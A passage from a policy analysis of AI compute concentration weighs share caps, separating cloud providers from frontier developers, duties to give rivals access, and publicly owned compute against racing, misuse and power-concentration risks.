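| A public cluster of 250,000 H100e | 5 | 160,000 | 12.5% |

#### A cap on shares

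A 10% cap would take about 780,000 H100e from Google, Meta and OpenAI, enough for two more capable developers. This would make it harder for one company to seize power. But it would also leave the three leaders exactly level, or four if Anthropic rented as many of the freed chips as the cap allowed. In models of racing, developers cut safety most when they are level. The newcomers could also misuse or publish a dangerous model.

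A cap set as a percentage of world compute wouldn't slow anyone down much. If the world total tripled in a year, each company's allowance would rise from 1.6 million to 4.8 million H100 equivalents. A cap fixed at a set amount of compute would slow the leaders, but smaller developers could then catch up with them.

The diffusion rule's absolute limits, by contrast, would have kept the number of capable actors low and the American lead large by holding companies elsewhere a year behind. But they would also have left more of the world's compute within reach of one government.

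#### Separating clouds from developers

Under a strict separation, a company that rents out compute could not develop frontier models. Google would have to sell DeepMind, which would then rent the 1.58 million H100e it uses. Meta rents out no compute, so it would be unaffected and would become the largest holder, slightly ahead of OpenAI.

The benefit is that an outside owner could cut off DeepMind's compute. Cloud companies would also lose a motive for using safety checks against competitors. But the leading developer's margin over its rivals would narrow, and DeepMind would need its own revenue to rent compute, which might push it to release models sooner.

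The US Department of Justice sought a much milder separation in its case against Google's search monopoly. In 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025 it dropped that request and asked only for advance notice of new investments. A sale would have reduced Google's influence over a competitor but would not have changed who used any chips.

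#### Duties to give rivals access

Existing access rules mostly help customers switch providers. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch since September 2025 and bans switching fees from January 2027, but it doesn't require a cloud company to rent scarce chips to a competitor. A stronger duty could add two capable developers if clouds had to offer them 800,000 H100e, or 5% of running compute. The leader's margin would stay the same if the clouds took those chips from their ordinary customers.

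More developers would mean more potential opponents of a company that tried to seize power, but also more places where misuse could begin. A duty to serve everyone could also conflict with screening, since a cloud company couldn't easily turn away a suspicious customer. The law would have to let the company refuse customers on published safety grounds and let those customers appeal to someone outside the company. Regulators could also limit each recipient to less compute than a dangerous training run needs, though this would do little to create serious rivals.

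Access rules can favour a country instead of small companies. The GAIN AI Act, which the US Senate added to its defence bill in 2025, would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Congress left it out of the final law. Such a rule might help small American developers, but it would raise the share of compute that the US government could command.

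#### Publicly owned compute

In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. That is about 250,000 H100e, fewer than the 325,000 required in the table, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would take roughly 117 days instead of 90. Nobody gains enough compute for a frontier run if scientists share the system in small portions, but if one government project can use the whole machine, that project comes close to being a capable actor, and the president would no longer need a private company's cooperation to use that much compute.

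Public compute has a different effect where little compute is under local control. The European Commission's plan of April 2025 proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", built with private partners and holding around 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were Blackwells, all five would total 1.25 million H100e, about 3% of the 39 million that chip companies had probably sold worldwide by September 2026. Of the four remedies, only public compute outside the United States would clearly reduce the share within the US government's reach, and at this size the reduction would be small.
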